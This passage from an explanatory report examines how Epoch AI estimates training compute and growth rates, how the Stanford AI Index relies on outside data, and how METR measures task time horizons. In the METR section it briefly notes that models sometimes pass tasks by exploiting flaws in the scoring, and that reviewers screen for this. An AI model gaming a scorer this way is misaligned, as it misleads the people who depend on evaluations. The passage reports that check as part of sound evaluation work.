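The second estimate is 16% higher. The two would agree if utilization were about 35%, but Meta reported 38–43% for its main configurations. The chip hours may include interrupted work or later training stages that the token count leaves out.

The peak speed is the easiest input to get wrong. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. Ordinary training doesn't use that feature, so using the larger figure would give an overestimate of 8.8 × 10^25 operations.

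Epoch AI lists the model at 3.8 × 10^25 and rates the estimate as high-precision. It calculated this figure from the parameter count and dataset size, so its agreement with the first calculation confirms only that the multiplication is right. Comparing this method with the one based on chip hours is a better check, since a misplaced zero in the token count would make the results differ by a factor of ten. But Meta supplied both the token count and the chip hours, whereas in the carbon dioxide record a second laboratory takes its own sample of the air.

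Epoch AI's notes on an earlier Meta model, Llama 2-70B, include the same comparison. This time the hardware method gives the lower figure, 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while counting gives 8.4 × 10^23. Epoch AI records a utilization of about 0.419 for the model, which corresponds to 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. So for well-documented models, the methods differ by perhaps 10–20%. An error of that size would be unacceptable in a carbon dioxide reading, but it matters little for a quantity that grows several-fold every year.

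### When the developer publishes little

Epoch labels its estimates by how uncertain they are. Each label stands for a 90% interval, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Label | True value should lie within | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

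When a compute estimate is labeled Speculative, the top of its range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI gives each model one label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three, so a compute estimate can be more certain than its label suggests.

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor the hardware, Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score and uses the median of these estimates.

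To check the method, Epoch removed known models from the data one at a time and estimated their compute as if it were secret. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in its table was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, where the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The estimates depend a good deal on which other models are used to fit the curve. Epoch estimated Llama 3.1 405B at 2.6 × 10^25 when it held out that model alone, and at 4.6 × 10^25 when it held out the whole Llama 3 family.

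The method overestimates the compute used by models newer than the curve it relies on, and the error grows with time because developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. For this reason Epoch declined to apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch also leaves out "reasoning" models, which do extra computation while answering. Because the estimates are derived from test scores, they can't be used to study how compute affects those scores. Epoch marks them so that users can filter them out.

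Epoch may have little information about how a model was trained. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, Epoch used comments from Anthropic suggesting that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and listed 3.4 × 10^25 as its estimate. A rough conversion gives a similar answer. At $2 per H100-hour, about the price Epoch assumed for Grok 4, $50 million buys 25 million hours, which at 40% utilization is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But "a few tens of millions" could as easily mean $30 million or $80 million, and Anthropic may pay a different price for its chips.

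The estimate for Claude Opus 4, a larger model from the same year, needs more steps. Epoch reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 was almost certainly larger than 3.5 Sonnet. It concluded that Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and listed 1.5 × 10^26 with the label Speculative. That fourfold range is far narrower than the range the label usually indicates. If the estimate for 3.5 Sonnet is wrong, the estimates for the later models are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

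For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumed how much further xAI had scaled up training. It estimated 246 million H100-hours and warned of "significant uncertainty" without giving an interval. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the model's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Together the two figures imply that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above Epoch's typical range for utilization. This may be because xAI did part of the work at 8-bit precision, for which the peak is twice as high. Although the chip hours and the FLOP appear on different pages, they aren't separate evidence, because both are based on the same vague statements by xAI.

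Epoch AI often lacks precise estimates for the largest models. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. Nine of the estimates were high-precision, and developers had directly reported only one of those nine figures. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gave no number. Another 22 models had probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they had reached it.

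Epoch's newer databases may help narrow these guesses. Epoch tracks sales and ownership of AI chips, and uses satellite images and permits to follow the construction of large data centers. In September 2026 it added estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The largest data center it knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If all of that capacity were used to train one model for 90 days at 40% utilization, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the estimate for Grok 4. This is an upper limit for the site over those 90 days, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

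### From single models to a growth rate

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A model counts as frontier if it was among the five with the most training compute when it was released. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. The difference between those rates compounds, so over five years 4-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and 6-fold growth by about 7,800.

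Epoch's detailed studies explain how it gets such a rate. It plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (years)

The yearly growth factor is 10^b, where b is the slope of the line, so a slope of 0.7 means 5-fold growth. Epoch gets an interval using a technique called the bootstrap. It draws a random sample of models from its list, allowing repeats, refits the line, and does this hundreds of times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes form the interval.

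Epoch has published several growth rates since 2022. The table shows the main ones, mostly from a 2024 study by Epoch AI.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models (2022 paper) | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3× (95%) |
| Notable models (2024 study) | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at release (2024 study) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
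| Ten largest at release (2024 study) | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models (2024 study) | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Frontier language models (2026 figure) | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

Only the first two rows are successive estimates of nearly the same thing. Epoch tripled its number of compute estimates between them and the growth rate hardly changed, which is good evidence that the original 98 models weren't an unusual sample. The second and last rows cover different groups of models over different periods, so they don't show that growth sped up from 4.1 to 5. The 9.5-fold rate for language models is high largely because they started small. They caught up with the biggest systems of other kinds around 2020, and growth in the largest language models then slowed to about 5-fold.

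Changing the definition of a large model can shift the estimated growth rate by more than the published interval suggests. In 2022 Epoch defined large models by how far they stood above the average of their time. In 2024 it switched to the ten largest, partly because the old definition was more sensitive to outliers. Applied to the same 2024 data, the old definition gives 3.7-fold growth (3.4–4.0) and the new one gives 5.3-fold (4.9–5.7). The intervals don't overlap, though each result is correct under its own definition.

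Individual models can also change the estimated growth rate. The 4.2-fold rate since 2018 excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems for playing the board game Go that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them raises the trend line just before 2018 and lowers the rate afterwards to 3.3-fold. Epoch gives a sensible reason for excluding them, reports both results, and says its findings about the slowdown are sensitive to such choices. It also tried every cutoff from the five largest models to the twenty largest, and the simple growth rate since 2010 stayed between 5.15- and 5.44-fold.

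In another analysis, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold. The product of these rates is 3.6-fold, below the 4.2-fold growth in training compute, because different models are missing different data. For models with data on all three factors, the product was 4.3-fold. This close match is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch calculated some of the compute figures from the same hardware details.

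The headline growth rate describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the most capable models. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about 5-fold a year.

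### How errors get into the slope

An error that is the same for every model does not affect the estimated growth rate. If Epoch understated every model's computation by a factor of three, the trend line would be lower on a logarithmic chart but have the same slope. Similarly, a constant offset in Scripps's carbon dioxide readings does not change the difference between one year and another.

Independent errors have a limited effect on the measured growth rate because they mostly offset one another. If Epoch had fifty models spread evenly over five years, each with an error typical of the Confident label, the errors would change the measured growth rate by no more than about 11% nine times out of ten.

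An error that affects mainly the newest models is more serious. Suppose that compute really grows 4.5-fold a year, so that after five years it has risen 4.5^5, or about 1,845 times. If Epoch understates the newest models threefold, it will see a rise of only 615 times. The fifth root of 615 is about 3.6, so it will report 3.6-fold growth. In general,

measured growth = true growth ÷ k^(1/T)

where k is the factor by which the newest models are too low and T is the length of the series in years. This version compares only the two ends of the series, but a fitted line gives nearly the same answer. With models spread evenly over the five years and only the final year's understated, the slope again comes out at about 3.6.

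Overstating the newest models' compute threefold would raise the measured growth rate to 5.6. Errors like this have less effect over a longer series, so understating the newest models threefold would lower a rate of 4.5 only to 4.2 over fifteen years. The current 5-fold estimate covers about six years, and the same understatement would lower it to 4.2, most of the way to the bottom of the published interval. The bootstrap can't detect this kind of error because it resamples the models but leaves their recorded compute values unchanged. If all the recent values are too low, nearly every resample will have the same error.

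It's unclear whether the recent figures are too high or too low. Epoch acknowledges that estimates from test scores tend to be too high for new models. Missing models probably make the figures too low, because the chart leaves out very large training runs that outsiders can't estimate. In 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the record had grown 5-fold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year later. Either developers fell behind the trend, or they trained larger models that outsiders couldn't estimate. These possibilities have very different implications for an official planning for the next few years, and the database alone can't show which is right.

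### Working without a reference standard

Epoch sometimes holds out a model with known compute and estimates that compute from test scores, much as NOAA does with its target cylinders. NOAA can trace a cylinder's value back to its own manometer, but Epoch's "true" compute for a held-out model is usually the product of a parameter count and a token count from the developer. No outside body keeps a set of training runs with certified compute that Epoch could check its methods against.

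Training compute is also less clearly defined than a carbon dioxide reading, which means the same thing at every laboratory. Epoch AI counts only a model's final training run, not the experiments that led up to it, so GPT-5 could use less training compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose. Developers can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch has no firm answer on whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one.

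Epoch relies on its readers and its own staff for corrections. It asks anyone who spots a mistake to send an email, and its notes on each estimate make mistakes easier to spot. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Epoch AI's public *Changelog* has only three entries, the latest from July 2025, which cover the documentation, definitions and display of the data. None records a correction to a particular model's compute. By contrast, NOAA's 2021 revision came with an equation for converting old values to new ones. Because Epoch updates its downloadable file daily, anyone who cites a growth rate calculated from it should keep a dated copy.

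Outside researchers reanalyze Epoch AI's data. Lohn (2023), which Epoch cites, found that compute growth at the frontier had slowed after about 2017, and Epoch later found a similar slowdown using a different definition of the frontier. Lohn's analysis tested how Epoch fits trend lines, but it couldn't test Epoch's compute estimates because it relied on them.

Epoch AI can improve the early part of its record by adding old models from their papers, a method Scripps and NOAA don't have. This works only if someone eventually publishes the details. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI still uses its estimate for that model as an example of a Speculative estimate, based on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

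## How the Stanford AI Index compiles other organizations' data

The Stanford AI Index often takes its numbers from databases that other organizations maintain, such as Epoch AI's. The first two sections of the 2026 edition cover AI models and computing hardware, and 18 of their 21 figures come from Epoch.

### From a century-long study to an annual report

The Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes AI100 as a periodic assessment of the field and its effects on society, planned to last a hundred years. AI100 started in December 2014 and issued its first report in September 2016. Russ Altman, its faculty director, said its leaders wanted "a more continuous set of collected metrics" to supplement the periodic reports.

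Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the Index. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, he recruited Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. The first edition, in 2017, tracked at least 18 measures, including published papers, startups, job openings and scores on speech recognition tests. Shoham acknowledged that the Index was still very US-centric. Its finding that enrollment had risen 45-fold over 30 years came from a single introductory course at Stanford.

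The AI Index's committee grew much faster than its staff, according to the team lists in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) and the latest edition.

| Edition | Steering committee | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 | 1 project manager |
| 2018 | 9 | 1 project manager |
| 2021 | 11 | 2 |
| 2026 | 18 | 2, plus 3 affiliated researchers and 2 students |

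All four founding members still serve on the committee. Perrault now chairs it with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, and six members joined in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI (2026). The series skips only one edition year, 2020. The 2018 edition came out in December and the 2021 edition in March.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, came out in April and is more than 400 pages long. Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy, and public opinion. Science and medicine have separate chapters for the first time.

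### How an edition comes together

The steering committee leads the report, Sha Sajadieh edits it, and Loredana Fattorini manages the research. A team this small can't survey employers, count software projects and estimate chip sales itself, so it gets much of its data from outside. The 2026 edition lists seven organizations that supplied data and credits their staff as contributors to particular chapters.

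| Supplier | What it does | Chapters that credit its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Estimates training compute and chip sales | Research and development |
| GitHub | Hosts software projects | Research and development |
| Zeki | Tracks technical talent | Research and development |
| Lightcast | Collects job postings | Economy |
| LinkedIn | Runs a professional network | Economy |
| Quid | Searches data on companies and investments | Economy |
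| McKinsey | Surveys companies about their use of AI | Economy, responsible AI |

Some of these suppliers also compile data from other organizations. Quid takes its investment data from Capital IQ, a financial database, and fills gaps with data from Crunchbase, another database. A figure for private investment in AI therefore passes from investors and companies to a database, then to Quid, and then to the Index. If an investor never disclosed the amount of a deal, nobody later in the chain can recover it.

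The Index's editors choose the measures, write the text and redraw the charts with a source line under each. They post the charts and raw data online, so anyone can check whether the two match. Checking the accuracy of the data usually means going to the organization that supplied it. For a LinkedIn series, that would require access to LinkedIn's own records.

### What the Index's staff measure themselves

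The staff also produce some original data. To count papers on responsible AI, they collect submissions from six conferences and search them for keywords such as "algorithmic fairness" and "differential privacy". People check the papers that match the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model screens the rest by title and abstract. One paper can count in several categories, so adding up the categories would overstate the total. Another team could repeat the count from public material, but a different keyword list or language model would give a somewhat different result.

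The staff also estimate the carbon emissions from training AI models, partly from Epoch's data on individual models. They put Grok 4's emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. That figure is far more precise than the inputs can support, since Epoch's estimate of the chip hours used to train Grok 4 came with a warning of "significant uncertainty". Any error in Epoch's data carries over into the Index's estimates.

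### The count of notable models

In April, the Index reported that the United States had produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China 30. The staff counted the entries in a copy of Epoch's database taken on February 12, 2026, rather than searching for models themselves. A revised version of the report uses a copy from April 22. The earlier numbers below are from the chapter as first released, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026).

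| Notable models | First release | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 50 | 59 |
| China, 2025 | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| All countries, 2025 | 95 | 102 |
| All countries, 2024 | 98 | 98 |

In under ten weeks, a small decline in notable models from 2024 to 2025 became a small increase. The text of the revised version still says that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. That is now wrong based on the published numbers, although the 2024 total comes from a chart that may leave out a few models Epoch hasn't categorized.

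The country counts rose by more than the overall total, partly because a model with authors in several countries counts once for each. But seven extra models could hardly add 18 to the country counts, so Epoch probably also changed the country labels of models already on its list.

Comparing editions produces a larger error. Fudan University gives the earlier counts for 2024 as 40 American models and 15 Chinese. The Next Web (2026) compared these with the new figures and reported that China's count had doubled from 15, while America's had grown more modestly. But the edition that gives China 30 models for 2025 also reports that releases fell in every major region. By February 2026, Epoch's database must therefore have listed more than 30 Chinese models from 2024, at least twice the earlier count for the same year.

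The Index's editors warn in a footnote that Epoch keeps adding old and new models and that yearly counts may not match the previous edition's. Each edition redraws the whole series from a new copy of Epoch's data, much as NOAA recalculated its old readings when it changed its scale. A careful user should take every year from the same edition and treat the latest year as incomplete, because Epoch has had the least time to add models for it.

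A change of supplier can break a series in the same way. None of the data suppliers that Stanford News listed in 2017 is among the seven in 2026, though the Index still gets Crunchbase's data through Quid. The first edition used job postings from Indeed and Monster, while the Index now works with Lightcast. If a new supplier found 30% more AI jobs than the old one in the same labor market, a line joining the two series would show a 30% jump even if employers had posted no extra jobs. The usual remedy is to collect both series for a year and rescale one to match the other, as Scripps could do after running its old and new analyzers side by side.

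The label for the counted models also changes as people repeat the number. Epoch calls them "notable", and a model can qualify through citations or its number of users. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), HAI's own summary of the report, calls them "top-tier". The revised count includes 20 models from OpenAI alone for 2025, many more than anyone would place at the top of the field in one year.

### What grew 3.3 times per year

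The opening page of the 2026 edition's first chapter discusses notable models and how little their developers disclose. It then reports that computing power for "these models" has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Most readers would take this to mean growth in training compute.

The 3.3 figure actually describes growth in the total computing capacity of AI chips from the major designers. A later section of the chapter uses it this way and credits Epoch AI. Epoch estimated how many AI chips each company sold in each quarter, mostly from financial documents. It then converted the sales into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips and fitted a trend line, which gave growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The total includes chips that serve customers or run experiments, as well as those that train notable models.

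Epoch AI publishes separate growth rates for training compute, including one for AI models in general since 2010. It updated its rates for frontier language models and chip sales in November 2026.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (the Index's figure) | since 2022 | 3.3× |
| The same quantity, November 2026 update | since 2024 | 2.5× |
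| Training compute of AI models | since 2010 | 4.4× |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× |

An official who confused the first row with the last, and read the Index's sentence as a statement about the largest training runs, would underestimate their growth over four years by a factor of about five. Over that period, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies a quantity by about 119, while 5-fold annual growth multiplies it by 625.

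The two rates are compatible because each of the largest training runs uses a small part of the world's chip supply, so the runs can grow faster than the supply for years. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, well under 1% of what the chips sold by the end of 2025 could deliver in a year.

The figure "3.3 times per year since 2022" can mislead even as a statement about chips. Epoch fitted its line to quarterly sales, but the Index applies the result to the total number of chips sold so far. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total will grow at that rate too. But the Index's chart starts counting from zero in 2022, so its early growth looks faster. Between successive third quarters, the total on the chart grew more than fivefold, then nearly fivefold, and then 3.3-fold.

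The fitted rate also depends on how Epoch handles the end of the series. Its table covers only part of the last quarter of 2025, so sales seem to fall by 60% in that quarter. Fitting a line to the whole table gives growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to the published figure, while leaving out the partial quarter gives about 3.9-fold. Both rates are within Epoch's interval, but the difference between them comes from missing data.

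### Why agreement with Epoch is not confirmation

When the AI Index reprints a growth rate from Epoch, it also reprints any error in Epoch's estimate. The two published figures match however large that error is, so a journalist who finds the same rate in both places has not found independent confirmation of it.

Scripps and NOAA measure atmospheric carbon dioxide separately, so a serious mistake by one laboratory would probably cause a noticeable difference between their readings. An error would cancel out only if both laboratories shared it. When the AI Index takes a figure from Epoch, it also takes any error in that figure, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

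Two different figures can also depend on the same estimate. The 2026 edition puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State. This figure comes from Epoch's estimates of chip sales, multiplied by each chip's rated power and then by about 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. The figure for computing capacity depends on the same sales estimates, so the two aren't separate evidence of how fast companies are building. If Epoch overestimated chip sales by a fifth, both figures would be a fifth too high. Readings from electricity meters would be a better check because they don't depend on the sales estimates.

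Besides Epoch's data, the Index uses results from Artificial Analysis in one of its charts of mathematics scores, so the Index and Artificial Analysis can't confirm each other's scores there either. The Index's editors call the report "independently sourced" in their introduction. Much of the data comes from outside the AI developers, but that doesn't make it independent of the other trackers.

### What a compiled survey adds, and where it falls short

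The Index's main advantage is breadth. Epoch has no series on medical trials, and METR doesn't ask the public whether it trusts governments to regulate AI. Someone preparing a minister for a hearing can find both subjects in the Index, with sources, without finding and comparing dozens of specialist publications. The Index also gives the public some access to data that few outsiders could assemble, from companies such as LinkedIn and Lightcast.

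The AI Index includes explanations that can keep correct numbers from misleading readers. The largest parameter counts that developers report have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the Index explains that this probably understates growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their largest models. It also notes that private investment figures leave out Chinese government funds, and that a count of data centers ignores how large each one is.

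Stanford gives the AI Index a permanent home and named editors whom readers can contact with corrections. Committee members from medicine, economics and computer science can recognize a poor measure in their own fields. This is a good reason to trust the Index's choice of sources and its explanations, but a weaker reason to trust a chip-sales estimate, because the committee's expertise can't replace sales data that companies keep private.

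Editorial review also misses errors. According to the first release, running OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year might use more water than 12 million people need to drink. The correct number was 1.2 million. The same chapter put the water use at up to 1.6 million kiloliters, which is only about a third of a liter a day for each of 12 million people, so a quick division would have exposed the mistake. Elsewhere, the editors note that training Grok 4 produced more emissions than an average car does in its lifetime, but by their own figures it produced about 1,150 times as much.

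The 2026 edition also describes Epoch's list of notable models as a manual selection rather than a census, and the chip estimates as better for broad trends than exact counts. Its editors write that they can't fully substantiate recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute because American developers haven't reported theirs. They warn that tests of AI capability are becoming harder to rely on.

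An annual report is a poor way to follow a rate that changes within the year. The Index published its 3.3-fold figure in April 2026. By November, Epoch AI put growth in quarterly chip sales at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anyone quoting the Index on chips or models can find Epoch's current figure by following the source line under the chart.

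## How METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis chart AI capability

Training compute and chip sales measure what developers put into AI models. Charting what the models can do is harder because ability has no obvious unit. METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each combine results from many tests into a capability index.

### From task timings to a time horizon

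METR begins with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions, any required files and a program that scores the result. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes people about 3 seconds. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes them about 8 hours.

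METR hires people with about five years' experience in these fields and times them. The first study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if three people finished a task in 20, 30 and 45 minutes and a fourth gave up, the task would count as 30 minutes long, which is the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45. The failed attempt would have no effect. If METR has no usable human times for a task, it estimates the length.

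METR then gives AI models the same tasks, along with software that lets them use a computer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model attempts each task six times independently. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rates. A research note by METR (2026) gives the equation, which is equivalent to

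probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Here is an invented model with nine runs at each of four tasks:

| Task length | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 9 | 33% |
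| 16 hours | 1 of 9 | 11% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For the 4-hour task, it gives 1 ÷ (1 + 4/2), or one third. The model's time horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks is two hours long. The same curve reaches 80% at 30 minutes, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success on tasks near that length was uneven. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

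The unit also depends on whose time METR measures. Its contractors start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take an experienced employee 20 minutes.

### The doubling every seven months

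Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months and that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached roughly 50 minutes. The 80% horizon was about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the New York Times that METR hadn't expected "such a straight line".

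METR also checked whether the trend depended on its tasks being unusually neat. Staff scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messier and neater ones. The exponential trend also appeared, with a shorter doubling time, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that another team had compiled.

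If the growth rate is steady, errors in the horizons affect a forecast fairly little. If every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later than forecast, which is just under two years at the March 2025 rate. An error in the growth rate matters more because its effect grows over time.

### New tasks, new rates

In January 2026 METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those.

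The table shows the horizons of six models before and after the change, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
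| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Almost every new estimate lies inside the old interval, but the estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, so the trend line became steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, original → 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
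| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× → 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× → 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× → 17× |

The top row combines METR's old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not retest, with its new estimates. In the other rows, how fast AI seemed to be improving depended heavily on the choice of tasks and even more on the choice of starting year. A headline that gives only "the METR doubling time" leaves out both choices.

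### When models outrun the longest tasks

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so METR had few failures to fit its curve to. Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 15 runs at a 4-hour task and 10 of 15 at a 16-hour task, the longest METR has. The curve through those two points falls to 50% at 64 hours, which gives the model a time horizon four times the length of the longest task. If one more of the 16-hour runs had failed, the horizon would be 28 hours.

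This is why METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, with a central estimate of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and the model's central estimate was already about half that in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast already looked too conservative, but did not take "the specific number literally".

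In a research note, METR tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the same runs. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which a model could have seen in training, cut the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at a few long optimization tasks in that group. In another test, METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

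The human times add more uncertainty. METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates for tasks without timings were within a factor of 4. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are likely to include many overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

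METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on May 8, 2026, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Mythos Preview was the last model on that version of the chart. METR's next large update, published on November 20, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

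The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. The summary gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four is close to the later figure for models since 2023.

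With the longer tasks, METR can fit the curve again, but timing people on them is expensive. To measure a 100-hour task three times, METR would have to pay for more than seven weeks of full-time work, and some of the people might fail the task.

### Two capability indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no human times in it. Epoch AI collects scores from many tests, few of which every model has taken, and works out how capable the models and how difficult the tests must be to produce those scores. Its equation is

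expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones.

An invented example shows how this compares models that have no test in common. Suppose α is 1 for both tests. Model A scores 50% on an easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one, so its capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore two units harder. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so it is two units more capable than A.

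Those units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is one-twentieth of the gap between the two models. A model that scores 150 is not "15% better" than one that scores 130, just as a 30°C day is not 50% hotter than a 20°C day.

METR's equation has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take to do a task, while Epoch infers it from the models' own results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes this as a trade-off. Epoch can combine many more tests because it doesn't need an outside unit such as time, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

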